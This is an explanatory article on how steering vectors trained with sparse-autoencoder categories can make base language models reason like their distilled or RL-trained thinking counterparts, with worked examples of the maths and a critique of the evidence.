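# Steering vectors that transfer step-by-step reasoning from thinking models to base language models

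## What are base models, thinking models and steering vectors?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, adds it to the text, and repeats. A *base model* has only been trained to predict text, which is called pretraining, with no further training to follow instructions or reason. A *thinking model* has had further training, after which it writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. Thinking models usually do much better than base models on hard mathematics and programming problems. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal state while it writes, to induce some behaviour.

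Researchers add steering vectors to a base model without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), then measure whether it reasons like its thinking counterpart. The central study is *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025). The October 2025 version and the 2026 version, which was published at the machine learning conference ICML, differ in method, models and conclusions, so numbers from one do not apply to the other.

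### Two ways to make a thinking model

In pretraining, the network predicts each token in existing text from the tokens before it. After each batch, an optimiser adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. Much of this text was mathematics and code, so the model had been trained on many worked solutions before anyone tried to teach it to reason. Given a question, a base model continues the text, which may mean producing a solution or a second question.

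One way to turn a base model into a thinking model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token prediction on a curated set of examples. If a stronger model, the teacher, wrote the reasoning in those examples, the result is a *distilled model*. DeepSeek built its examples by sampling several responses to each prompt from a model partway through its own reasoning training. It kept only the correct responses and filtered out those that mixed languages or were hard to read. This gave about 600,000 reasoning samples, and the company added some 200,000 on other subjects such as writing and translation. The models trained on these samples form the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), they include Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion. The samples average about 5,355 tokens each,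 so the whole collection holds roughly 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base.

The other way is reinforcement learning (RL), which needs no teacher text. The model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and the optimiser makes the tokens in the correct answers more probable. A model that developers make like this is an *RL-trained model*. DeepSeek's version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base and wrote 16 answers to every question. The training procedure then compared each answer's reward *r* with the rewards of its group:

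advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct, that a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and that there is no separate reward for format (DeepSeek used one). The group mean is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The weight update then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This kind of training therefore depends on the model already reaching correct answers some of the time.

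It can go a long way from there. On AIME 2024, a competition for high school students, DeepSeek-R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the course of training, and its answers grew much longer. Guo and colleagues also counted the word "wait", a common sign that the model is about to reconsider a step. It was almost absent early in training and surged after step 8,000 of about 10,400, although nobody had shown the model examples of such text. (The better-known DeepSeek-R1 mixes the two methods, with rounds of both SFT and RL.)

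Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, took the same approach with Qwen2.5 base models and published their code, data and weights. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. They dropped problems that a language model never solved in repeated attempts or solved too easily. The resulting ORZ models are useful for comparison with the distilled ones because RL was applied directly to the base models, without SFT, whereas a distilled model learns to imitate text that it might never have produced by itself.

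### The residual stream and the steering equation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, which is a list of 1,536 numbers in Qwen2.5-1.5B. At each position, every layer uses the current vector and information from earlier positions to compute an update, then adds it to the vector. This running vector is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

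Since the layers themselves work by addition, a researcher can add something too. Let **h** be the residual stream at some layer and token position, **v** a steering vector of the same length, and α a number called the steering coefficient. Steering replaces **h** with

**h′** = **h** + α**v**

and lets the remaining layers carry on from **h′**. A negative α subtracts the vector, which ought to suppress the behaviour.

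A toy model with a residual stream of two numbers shows the effect. Let the first number be the score of the token "Therefore" and the second the score of "Wait", and let **h** = (3, 1). The usual conversion from scores to probabilities (the softmax) gives "Therefore" 88% and "Wait" 12%. Now take **v** = (−0.5, 1):

| α | **h′** | Probability of "Therefore" | Probability of "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
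| 0 | (3, 1) | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | (2.5, 2) | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | (2, 3) | 27% | 73% |
| 10 | (−2, 11) | about 0% | about 100% |

The effect depends on the size of the coefficient α and the positions where the vector is added. At α = 2, the model will probably stop and reconsider. At α = 10, the vector overwhelms whatever the model had computed about the problem, and adding it at every position would make the model output "Wait" over and over. In a real model, researchers usually add the vector at an intermediate layer, and the later layers can turn a single addition into a whole sentence of a certain kind.

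Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a neural network represents certain concepts and behaviours as directions in the space of its activations (internal vectors). If backtracking has such a direction, moving the residual stream along it should make the model backtrack more.

### GSM8K, MATH500 and the gap recovered

Most of the numerical results in this literature come from two sets of math questions, of which GSM8K is the easier. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had human writers compose about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each needing two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver must find how many each person gets (six). The test portion has 1,319 questions (*Skywork-Math*, 2024), and every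 answer is a whole number, so a short script can grade it.

MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, a dataset of 12,500 American high school competition problems that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). MATH covers seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. MATH500 is the representative subset of its test questions that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues used to test their models in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). An easy problem in the Hugging Face copy of MATH500 is to find the sixth term of an arithmetic sequence whose fourth term is 200 and eighth term is 500 (the answer is 350). A harder problem from MATH is to find the product of the real parts of the two solutions of x² + 2x = i, which is (1 − √2)/2.

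Only the final answer counts toward the score. In MATH, the answer is in a marked box, and a program compares it with the reference answer after removing harmless differences in format, such as 0.5 versus 1/2. *Skywork-Math* found that different grading scripts can change a MATH score by up to 5%, so a small difference between two papers may come from the grading scripts. It may also be due to chance, since a score near 60% on 500 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points. Cobbe and colleagues also point out that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed steps.

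The best models now solve nearly all of MATH500. Hendrycks and colleagues measured accuracies between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH in 2021, whereas Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists GPT-5 at 99.4% on the subset. Small base models still have much room to improve, so MATH500 remains useful here.

To express how much of a thinking model's advantage steering has reproduced, the central study uses the *gap recovered*. Its steered system is a *hybrid model*: the base model writes the text, while the thinking model's activations decide when to steer it and with which vector. The formula is

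gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (thinking accuracy − base accuracy)

If a base model scores 40%, a thinking model 70% and a hybrid 55%, the hybrid has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the gap recovered is 50%. If the thinking model had scored only 60%, the same 15-point gain would have given a gap recovered of 75%. A high percentage can therefore come from a large gain or a small gap, so the raw accuracies are always worth checking.

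### From steering thinking models to steering base models

The idea grew out of a workshop study from earlier in 2025 by the same five researchers, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025). They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with models that do not think at length, such as GPT-4o, on 300 tasks in 10 categories. They identified several behaviours typical of thinking models: backtracking (giving up an approach and trying another), expressing uncertainty, and making up examples to test a hypothesis. They then used steering vectors to strengthen and weaken these behaviours in two of the distilled models.

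In a longer version of the study, with 500 tasks and three distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues had GPT-4o label the sentences in each chain of reasoning by behaviour. For backtracking, they averaged the residual stream over the passages with that label and subtracted the average over the full dataset. The difference is a vector associated with backtracking in particular. They estimated the layer at which the vector most affected the next token (layer 12 in the distilled Llama-8B, layer 29 in the distilled Qwen-14B) and tested it there on 50 new tasks. Adding the vector increased the share of text in which the model backtracked, and subtracting it reduced that share.

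This is decent evidence that the behaviours have directions in thinking models, but it is not evidence about base models, because the vectors came from distilled models and were added back to the same models, which already backtracked without steering. Most of the comparison models were instruction-tuned, so they were not strictly base models either. The comparison models averaged 14.4 sentences per answer, against 27.6 for the thinking models, and backtracked less, but they may have lacked the skill or just seldom used it. The steering experiment also measured how often a behaviour appeared, not whether the answers improved.

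The next question was whether steering could make a base model reason well enough to solve more problems. To test this, the researchers changed how they obtained the vectors. Both versions of the central study optimise the vectors in the base model on text from the thinking model, rather than subtracting one set of activations from another.

Two hypotheses are at stake. On the first, the training that produces a thinking model teaches new reasoning skills. A base model would then be unable to carry out a useful check or a useful change of approach, and no vector could make it do so. On the second, pretraining has already supplied the skills, and the later training mostly teaches when to use them. (The October 2025 version lists other proposals too, for instance that longer answers help simply because they allow more computation.)

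Steering can help test whether a base model already has a reasoning skill because a vector is so small. Venhoff and colleagues argue in the October 2025 version of their paper that a handful of vectors cannot contain the solutions to hundreds of different problems. So if adding the vectors raises accuracy, much of what the model needs to solve those problems must come from its own weights. Failure is harder to interpret, because the base model may lack the skill or the researchers may not have found the right vector.

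Earlier work had already given reasons to take the second hypothesis seriously. Guo and colleagues concluded from their RL runs that pretrained models have considerable potential for complex reasoning, which they credit to the reasoning text in the pretraining data. They also concede that some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so a skill "already present" in a base model may come partly from other language models. The choice of base model also matters. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5 base models show strong self-reflection before any RL, and warned that these models may not be representative. Most of the base models in the October 2025 version belong to that family.

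## How are the reasoning behaviours to be transferred identified?

Steering a base model toward particular kinds of reasoning step requires a list of those kinds. The earlier workshop study used a fixed list of behaviours, which could leave out steps that nobody thought to look for. In the central study, Venhoff and colleagues instead group sentences by the thinking model's activations, then have a language model name the groups. The groups later help select training text for the steering vectors and choose a vector during generation. The grouping procedure is largely the same in the October 2025 and 2026 versions.

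### From answers to sentence activations

The thinking model first answers 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers subjects such as law, economics, medicine and physics. A script then splits its text at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. This gives 430,122 "sentences", or about 36 per question, though some of the published examples contain two or more actual sentences.

The researchers average the residual stream at a given layer over the tokens in each sentence, so a 20-token sentence in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B becomes a single vector of 1,536 numbers. They use sentences because a token is usually too small to be a reasoning step, while a paragraph may contain several.

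### Sorting sentences with a small sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features. Venhoff and colleagues use a Top-K SAE, which allows only K features to be active for each input. For a sentence vector **x**, the encoder, decoder and loss are

**z** = TopK(E(**x** − **a**))

**x̂** = D**z** + **b**

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖²

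The encoder matrix E has one row per feature and gives each feature a score. TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix D is one feature's direction in activation space. The reconstruction **x̂** is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its feature's score, plus an offset **b**. There is a similar offset **a** on the input side. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to bring **x̂** close to **x**, and uses no labels.

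Venhoff and colleagues set K to 3 because they assumed that a sentence performs one reasoning function, or at most three. Suppose the set of features, called the dictionary, contains five, and a sentence gets the scores 0.2, 3.1, 0.4, 1.5 and −0.1. The SAE keeps the three highest scores, 3.1, 1.5 and 0.4, and rebuilds the whole vector from only those features. The sentence goes into the second category because the second feature has the highest score.

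Interpretability researchers usually make the dictionary much larger than the input, so that features can be very specific. For example, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained an SAE with about 131,000 features on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Venhoff and colleagues instead tried dictionaries of 5 to 50 features. An SAE with 15 features can't have a separate feature for every topic and turn of phrase. The loss falls most when each feature captures something that many sentences share, so the features behave like clusters, except that a sentence can belong to three clusters to different degrees.

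The October 2025 version presents this limit as a way to exclude incidental features of language and keep the fundamental kinds of reasoning. The loss cannot guarantee this, because it favours any direction that explains much of the variation between sentences, and subject matter or writing style may explain as much of it as reasoning does.

### Naming and scoring the categories

SAE features have no names, so the researchers use OpenAI's o4-mini to label them. They give it the 100 sentences that activate each feature most, along with 100 random sentences from the same cluster, and it writes a short title and a description of what the category includes and excludes.

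A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then grades the categories in three ways:

- **Consistency.** The judge reads a title and description and decides which sentences in a mixed sample belong to the category. The score is F1, which combines precision (how many of the accepted sentences belong) with recall (how many of the belonging sentences the judge accepts). With a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5, F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. The researchers average it over all categories.
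- **Completeness.** The judge rates from 0 to 10 how well a sentence fits its assigned category. Low ratings suggest that the list lacks a category the sentence needs.
- **Independence.** The judge rates the similarity of every pair of categories from 0 to 10, and the score is the share of pairs below 5. Fifteen categories make 105 pairs, so if 84 of them fall below 5, independence is 0.8.

The researchers trained SAEs at six layers of each thinking model and at ten dictionary sizes, from 5 to 50 in steps of 5, for a total of 60 SAEs per model. They rescaled each of the three measures within a model, so that the best configuration gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and then averaged them. This average can be used to rank configurations of one model, but not to compare the quality of categories between models or to judge whether even the best set is good.

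Large dictionaries tended to score well, but the gains flattened at an "elbow" between 10 and 20 categories. (Another passage in the October 2025 version puts the best size at 15 to 25.) Each category needs its own steering vector, which gave the researchers a practical reason to stop near the elbow. The dictionaries in the October 2025 version had 5 to 25 features, and those in the 2026 version have 5 to 15. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B went from 25 to 15, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B kept 5, which is below the elbow. One of those five, Metacognitive Markers, groups pauses ("Let me think", "Hmm") with changes of mind ("Wait").

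### The categories of a distilled and an RL-trained model

The 2026 version allows a close comparison between the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and the RL-trained model ORZ-32B. Both began as Qwen2.5 base models of the same size, and both have 15 categories from layer 27. The rows below pair categories with similar functions and give an example from each model. Some examples are shortened.

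| Job | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | ORZ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the problem | Problem Framing: "Okay, so I need to figure out…" | Problem Decomposition: "Let's break down the problem step by step." |
| Starting a calculation | Computational Step Initiation: "Let me compute this step by step." | Performing Calculations: "Now, let's substitute these values into the equation." |
| Arithmetic | Intermediate Numerical Computations: "Let's see, 1.38 * 273 is approximately 376.74…" | Numeric Calculation Steps: "Profit in USD = 17.856 - 12.80435 = 5.05165 USD" |
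| Recalling science and formulas | Recalling Scientific Laws and Formulas: "It's defined as the ratio of stress to strain…" | Recalling Mathematical Formulas: Q = kA(T₁ − T₂)/L |
| Checking | Verifying Intermediate Results: "Hmm, that seems correct." | No close match; the nearest is Evaluating Options: "But this scenario is less likely…" |
| Laying out sections | No close match | Structuring Problem-Solving Steps: "Step 5: Properties of Copper" |

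Both models restate the given data, recall facts, calculate and draw conclusions, but the distilled model does so in a hesitant first person, while ORZ-32B writes more like a textbook, with headings and definitions of symbols. Of the two, only the distilled model has a category for expressing uncertainty.

Because ORZ-32B has no category for checking, the researchers have no separate checking vector to train from this model. ORZ-32B may still doubt or check its work. Its checks may be too rare to get their own feature among the 15, or they may fall under Evaluating Options.

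### Are the categories distinct mechanisms?

Venhoff and colleagues call the categories reasoning mechanisms, meaning individual operations such as verifying a result or setting a subgoal. If the categories are real operations, they should not depend on the random numbers used to start SAE training. In large SAEs, the features often do depend on them. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data with different random seeds, then matched their features using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing between two sets. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Only 30% of the features in their Llama SAE were shared.

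In this kind of test, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched in an SAE trained on ORZ-7B, so the categories are unlikely to be an accident of initialisation. The comparison with 30% is less impressive than it looks, because Paulo and Belrose also found that smaller dictionaries share more features. The test covers only one model, and it used an SAE with 15 features at layer 16, whereas the ORZ-7B taxonomy in the 2026 version has 10 features at layer 20.

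Stability is still a mildly good sign. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the stable features of an SAE carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface forms. They also found that unstable features tend to lie in regions of activation space that recur from run to run, so two SAEs can find the same region but divide it into different features.

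The categories change with the size of the SAE's dictionary. With 25 features, the SAE for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has one category for "Let me think" and another for breaking a problem down step by step. With 15 features at the same layer, a single category of self-prompts covers both. Neither division is obviously right, so the number of categories is better understood as the researchers' choice than as a count of the model's mechanisms. Venhoff and colleagues say in the October 2025 version that other clustering methods or hand-made lists would probably have served their purposes about as well. That seems right for the steering experiments, which only need a workable way to divide up the text.

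The category names are fairly accurate but leave room for interpretation. When people checked the labels of 15 ORZ-7B categories, 14 matched at least partly. The October 2025 version lists a QwQ-32B category called Planning Next Steps, with "Let me think again" as its example. In the 2026 version, the category with the example "Let me think" is called Meta-Cognitive Checkins. Planning and pausing to reflect are different operations, but a sentence this short could be an example of either.

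The scores are less well supported. In the October 2025 version, the researchers acknowledged that they had not yet compared their grading judges with human judgement. The 2026 version includes that comparison, and overall agreement was only 0.45 to 0.52, where 1 is full agreement. The judges' scores determined which layers and dictionary sizes looked best, so the elbow at 10 to 20 is a rough guide at most.

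The independence score may also overstate how separate the categories are in the model, because it comes from GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons of written descriptions, and o4-mini was instructed to state what each category excludes. The researchers first tried to measure independence from the SAE itself, by comparing the directions of its decoder columns. Distinct mechanisms should have clearly different directions, but the columns were almost parallel, with cosine similarities close to 1 in every configuration, so the researchers switched to comparing the descriptions.

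The categories can differ even though the decoder columns are nearly parallel. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but an encoder could sort sentences by the second number alone. The columns may be nearly parallel because all the sentences share a large component that each column helps to reconstruct. This does not directly affect the steering vectors, because the researchers optimise them separately in the base model. Still, the decoder is not positive evidence that the mechanisms are distinct. The seed test is also weaker, because if all the columns in both SAEs point in almost the same direction, a decoder similarity above 0.7 is easy to reach and the 93.3% depends mostly on the encoder.

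A feature could also be stable and well named but respond to wording instead of reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, using features that were much more active on reasoning text than on other text. They took a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature and inserted them into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this was enough to activate 45% to 90% of the features. For each remaining feature, a language model wrote text without reasoning that activated it and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not, so no feature passed all the tests.

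Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. A sparse code can represent a cue such as "wait" with one feature because the cue looks much the same every time. The reasoning around it varies in phrasing and structure, so it is spread over many directions, and the pressure to use few features removes most of it from the code.

Their result does not automatically apply here, because they selected features by contrasting reasoning with other text, whereas Venhoff and colleagues cluster sentences within reasoning text. Averaging over a sentence also dilutes the effect of any one word. However, some of the top examples consist almost entirely of cue phrases, such as "Wait, but wait" and "That seems right". The consistency score cannot show whether the categories depend on such phrases, because the descriptions given to the judge list typical phrases. A better test would be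 to rewrite the sentences without those phrases and check whether they stay in the same category.

A larger dictionary does not necessarily separate behaviours more cleanly. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 2,048 features on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's activations at the breaks between reasoning steps. GPT-5 labelled the steps as reflection (re-examining earlier work), backtracking or other. The features for reflection and backtracking overlapped considerably, although both were distinct from the rest. The separation was generally better in later layers, whereas Venhoff and colleagues chose layer 4 of 28 for the same model.

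Zhang and colleagues found that such features can affect behaviour. On AIME 2025 problems, the thinking model produced 90.5 reflection steps without intervention, as few as 58.6 when they weakened the reflection direction, and as many as 166.9 when they strengthened it. This is better evidence for a mechanism than any label, but they tested only their own SAE and a model that already reflects.

The content of the questions also shapes the categories. The distilled 32B model has four categories for recall, one each for general facts, scientific laws, formulas and legal rules. If recall were one mechanism, there would be little reason to split it by subject. One of QwQ-32B's ten categories consists largely of guesses about answer options the model was not given, which seems to be a product of the prompts.

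Venhoff and colleagues also note a tilt toward mathematics in the 2026 version. At least six of the distilled 32B model's 15 categories deal mainly with numbers, formulas or symbols, and one deals with law. This suits experiments on GSM8K and MATH500, but for legal reasoning, separate categories for applying a precedent and distinguishing one would probably be more useful than several for calculation.

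## How are the steering vectors computed?

Venhoff and colleagues train a vector for each category of reasoning step to make the base model write that kind of step. In both versions of the paper, they use gradient descent, which starts with some vector and makes small adjustments that each bring the model's output closer to a target text. In the October 2025 version, they also cite the formula for another method, which records a model's activations in two conditions and subtracts one average from the other.

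### The difference of means

The simplest recipe is

**v** = E[**h**(target)] − E[**h**(baseline)]

where E stands for an average, **h**(target) is the residual stream at some layer while the model shows the behaviour, and **h**(baseline) is the residual stream at the same layer in a comparison condition. Suppose the average is (2, 5) over passages in which a model checks its work and (2, 1) over all of its text. Then **v** = (0, 4). The first number is the same in both conditions, so it cancels, and the second presumably has something to do with checking.

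The earlier study of distilled models used this method for backtracking and other behaviours. Venhoff and colleagues included the token just before each labelled passage in the average to capture the decision to backtrack as well as the backtracking itself. They also rescaled every vector to the length of the model's mean activation at that layer, so that vectors for different behaviours would have comparable strength.

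The recipe needs no training, and in one sense it is optimal. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) contains a proof that, for pairs of target and baseline activations, the mean difference is the constant vector that minimises

E‖**h**(baseline) + **v** − **h**(target)‖²

The gradient of this expression with respect to **v** is 2**v** − 2E[**h**(target) − **h**(baseline)], which is zero only when **v** is the mean difference. So no other constant vector brings the baseline activations closer, on average, to the target ones. But the expression depends only on distances between activations, not on the text the model then writes.

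The mean can also be a poor summary of the individual differences. If the difference is (2, 1) for half of the examples and (−2, 1) for the other half, the mean is (0, 1), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with either. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the individual differences point in roughly the same direction as their mean. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the difference and how well steering worked.

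In the October 2025 version of the central study, the subscript "base" in the formula refers to a baseline condition, though it is easy to misread as "base model". The study's example uses a single model that produces factual text in one condition and misleading text in the other, with no base model involved.

### Subtracting a base model from a thinking model

Still, one could subtract one model from the other. Give both models the same text and, at each token position, compute

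**δ** = **h**(thinking model) − **h**(base model)

Because both models read the same text, its topic and wording mostly cancel in the subtraction, and what remains comes from the further training. The subtraction makes sense because the thinking model was trained from the base model, so their residual streams have the same number of dimensions and roughly the same coordinates. Averaging **δ** over many positions gives a constant vector that one could add to the base model.

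Such differences do contain information about the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The researchers averaged the activation difference at the middle layer over 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text, separately for each of the first five token positions. When they added it to a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the model answered an unrelated request for a joke with a heading about cakes. The difference therefore partly reflected the topic and format of the training data. A difference between a thinking model and its base model could likewise reflect much of the thinking model's style. The model they steered was also the fine-tuned one, whose weights had already changed.

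**δ** may fail in the base model mainly because that model's weights have not changed. Adding **δ** at layer 12 gives layer 13 an activation that resembles the thinking model's, but layer 13 and all the layers above it still have their pretraining weights. If the further training changed those layers so that some signal makes the thinking model reconsider, the same signal may have no effect in the base model.

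Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a case that fits this explanation. They computed one backtracking vector from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and another from those of its distilled version, using the same reasoning text for both. Each vector is the difference between a single model's activations on different passages. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and either one made the distilled model backtrack more, but neither made the base model backtrack.

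Mathematically, an added vector also cannot imitate every effect of fine-tuning. According to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), fine-tuning inside a layer changes the update that the layer computes but not the incoming residual stream, whereas steering after the layer acts on the sum of the two. Each method can therefore express functions that the other cannot. A constant vector is even more limited because it adds the same numbers for every problem.

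This last limit may matter less in practice than expected. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) divided the difference between an adapted model and its original into a part shared by all inputs and a part that varies with the input. They adapted 18 models to 17 tasks with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The shared part accounted for 83% of the difference, measured by squared length. When they replaced LoRA's contribution at every adapted matrix with its average, the models kept 85% of the accuracy gain.

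However, even where a constant vector is enough, subtraction may not be the best way to find it. Gröger and colleagues found that vectors extracted as mean differences mostly performed well below trained ones. Their tasks also differ from long chains of reasoning. On six of them, LoRA kept 83% of its gain when it was active only while the model read the question, and 12% when active only while the model wrote the answer. The central study steers the model while it writes.

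Subtraction sometimes works across models. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Viscot-steer*, took vectors from DeepEyes-7B, a vision-language model trained to mark relevant parts of an image as it reasons. They prompted it with and without an instruction to reason, and with and without an instruction to mark image regions, then averaged the differences over 1,000 examples. They added the resulting vectors to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model DeepEyes-7B was built from. Its accuracy on V*, a test of fine visual detail, rose from 75.9% to 93.7%, above DeepEyes-7B's own 88.5%. On another benchmark, HR-Bench 4K, its accuracy rose from 68.1% to 73.1%.

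Adding a difference of activations can improve the original model, but it isn't guaranteed to, so one has to add the vector and see what the model writes. Gradient descent includes this check in the computation, because each step depends on how the vector changes the base model's predictions.

### The October 2025 procedure

Venhoff and colleagues also give a related reason for training their vectors, which is that the directions the SAE finds explain how sentences vary but may not affect the model's behaviour. They therefore use the SAE only to choose training text, and search for the vectors separately in the base model with an optimisation method from Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan.

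For each category, the researchers first took the 8,192 sentences with the highest SAE activation. With 15 categories of equal size, each would contain about 28,700 of the 430,122 sentences, so this step would keep roughly the clearest 30%. They then measured how unlikely each of these sentences was under the base model, given all the thinking model's preceding text, and kept the 2,048 least likely.

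The measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For example, if the base model gives the three tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the average negative log-probability is 1.07 and the perplexity is about 2.9. The model is then about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens each time.

The filter makes sense because training on a sentence the base model would have written anyway does little to change the vector. But rare names, odd notation and mistakes also have high perplexity. The filter cannot distinguish ordinary reasoning steps that contain them from surprising reasoning steps, so some of the 2,048 examples are probably ordinary steps.

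A training example consists of a prompt, the thinking model's text up to the selected sentence, and the sentence itself as the target. The prompt contains the question and asks for a step-by-step explanation. The base model reads all of this while the researchers add the vectors to its residual stream at every token position, at one layer. For a target sentence with tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is the usual cross-entropy:

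loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, earlier text, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; steered by **b** + **v**_c)

Here **v**_c is the vector for category c, and **b** is the bias vector. Only the target sentence counts toward the loss. In the three-token example above, the loss starts at 1.07. If a change to **v**_c raises the probability of the first token from 0.1 to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.61. The base model's weights are frozen, so the optimiser can lower the loss only by changing **v**_c.

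Training ran for up to 50 iterations, with minibatches of six examples and a learning rate that declined from 0.01. It stopped early if the loss went five steps without improving by at least 0.01.

The bias vector **b** is meant to capture what the thinking model does throughout its text, such as writing in the first person. The researchers trained it on a random sample of the thinking model's responses rather than on one category. They then kept it fixed and added it while they trained the category vectors, so that each category vector had to supply only what **b** did not. This separation may be incomplete, because several category vectors can still learn the same habit if their selected sentences share it and it is rare in the random sample.

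The researchers added the vectors at about 37% of the model's depth and justified this choice with layer estimates from their earlier study of distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues made those estimates using attribution patching. They multiplied each layer's difference-of-means vector by the gradient of the model's output with respect to the residual stream, which approximates how much adding the vector would change the next-token probabilities. They excluded early layers where the vectors mostly reflected particular tokens.

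The 37% matches the distilled Llama-8B, where the same layer came out best for every behaviour they tested. In the Qwen models the best layers were deeper:

| Distilled model | Layers chosen in the earlier study | Share of depth | Layer at 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 12 of 32 | 37.5% | 12 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 15 to 18 of 28 | 54–64% | 10 |
| Qwen-14B | 24 to 29 of 48 | 50–60% | 18 |

Four of the five pairs of models in the October 2025 version have a Qwen base model, so the 37% rule had direct support for only one pair. It may still have been a reasonable choice for the other four, because the earlier study estimated the effect of extracted vectors in distilled models, and a vector trained inside a base model may work well at a different depth. But a weak result for a Qwen model could be due to the choice of layer rather than a missing skill.

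The October 2025 version reports that the vectors converge successfully across different models and sizes, and presents this as a sign that base models contain directions for the reasoning behaviours. Convergence can't support a conclusion that strong. A falling loss means that the vector has made the thinking model's sentences more probable, which it could do partly by promoting words such as "Hmm". Gradient descent can also find a direction that the base model never uses when it writes by itself. Extraction has an advantage here because it starts from activations that a model produced naturally. The accuracy tests measure whether a trained vector leads to useful reasoning.

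### The 2026 procedure

In the 2026 version, Venhoff and colleagues train the vectors on single tokens instead of sentences. The thinking model first answers a set of questions. The researchers then feed its text through the base model, which predicts the next token at every position, a method called teacher forcing. Because the base model reads the thinking model's text rather than its own, a different prediction at one position does not affect the comparison at later positions.

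The training data consists of positions where the two models predict different next tokens. If both models would continue "96 / 16 =" with "6", there is nothing to correct. Steering might help at the next position if the base model would conclude there while the thinking model would pause to check. The SAE labels each position where the models disagree with its highest-scoring category.

The vectors form a matrix V with one row, V_c, for each category. A small neural network produces the steering coefficient, so the steered residual stream is

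**h′** = **h** + α(**h**, c) · V_c

The network takes the residual stream **h** and the category c as input and outputs a single number, α. The researchers train it jointly with V while the base model stays frozen. There is no separate bias vector, so anything the categories share, including style, must be in the rows of V.

In the October 2025 version, the hybrid model tried several coefficient values during generation instead of using a learned one. A learned coefficient can vary with context, so the category vector no longer has to suit every position equally well. For example, the coefficient can be large where the base model is far from producing the right reasoning step and close to zero where little steering is needed.

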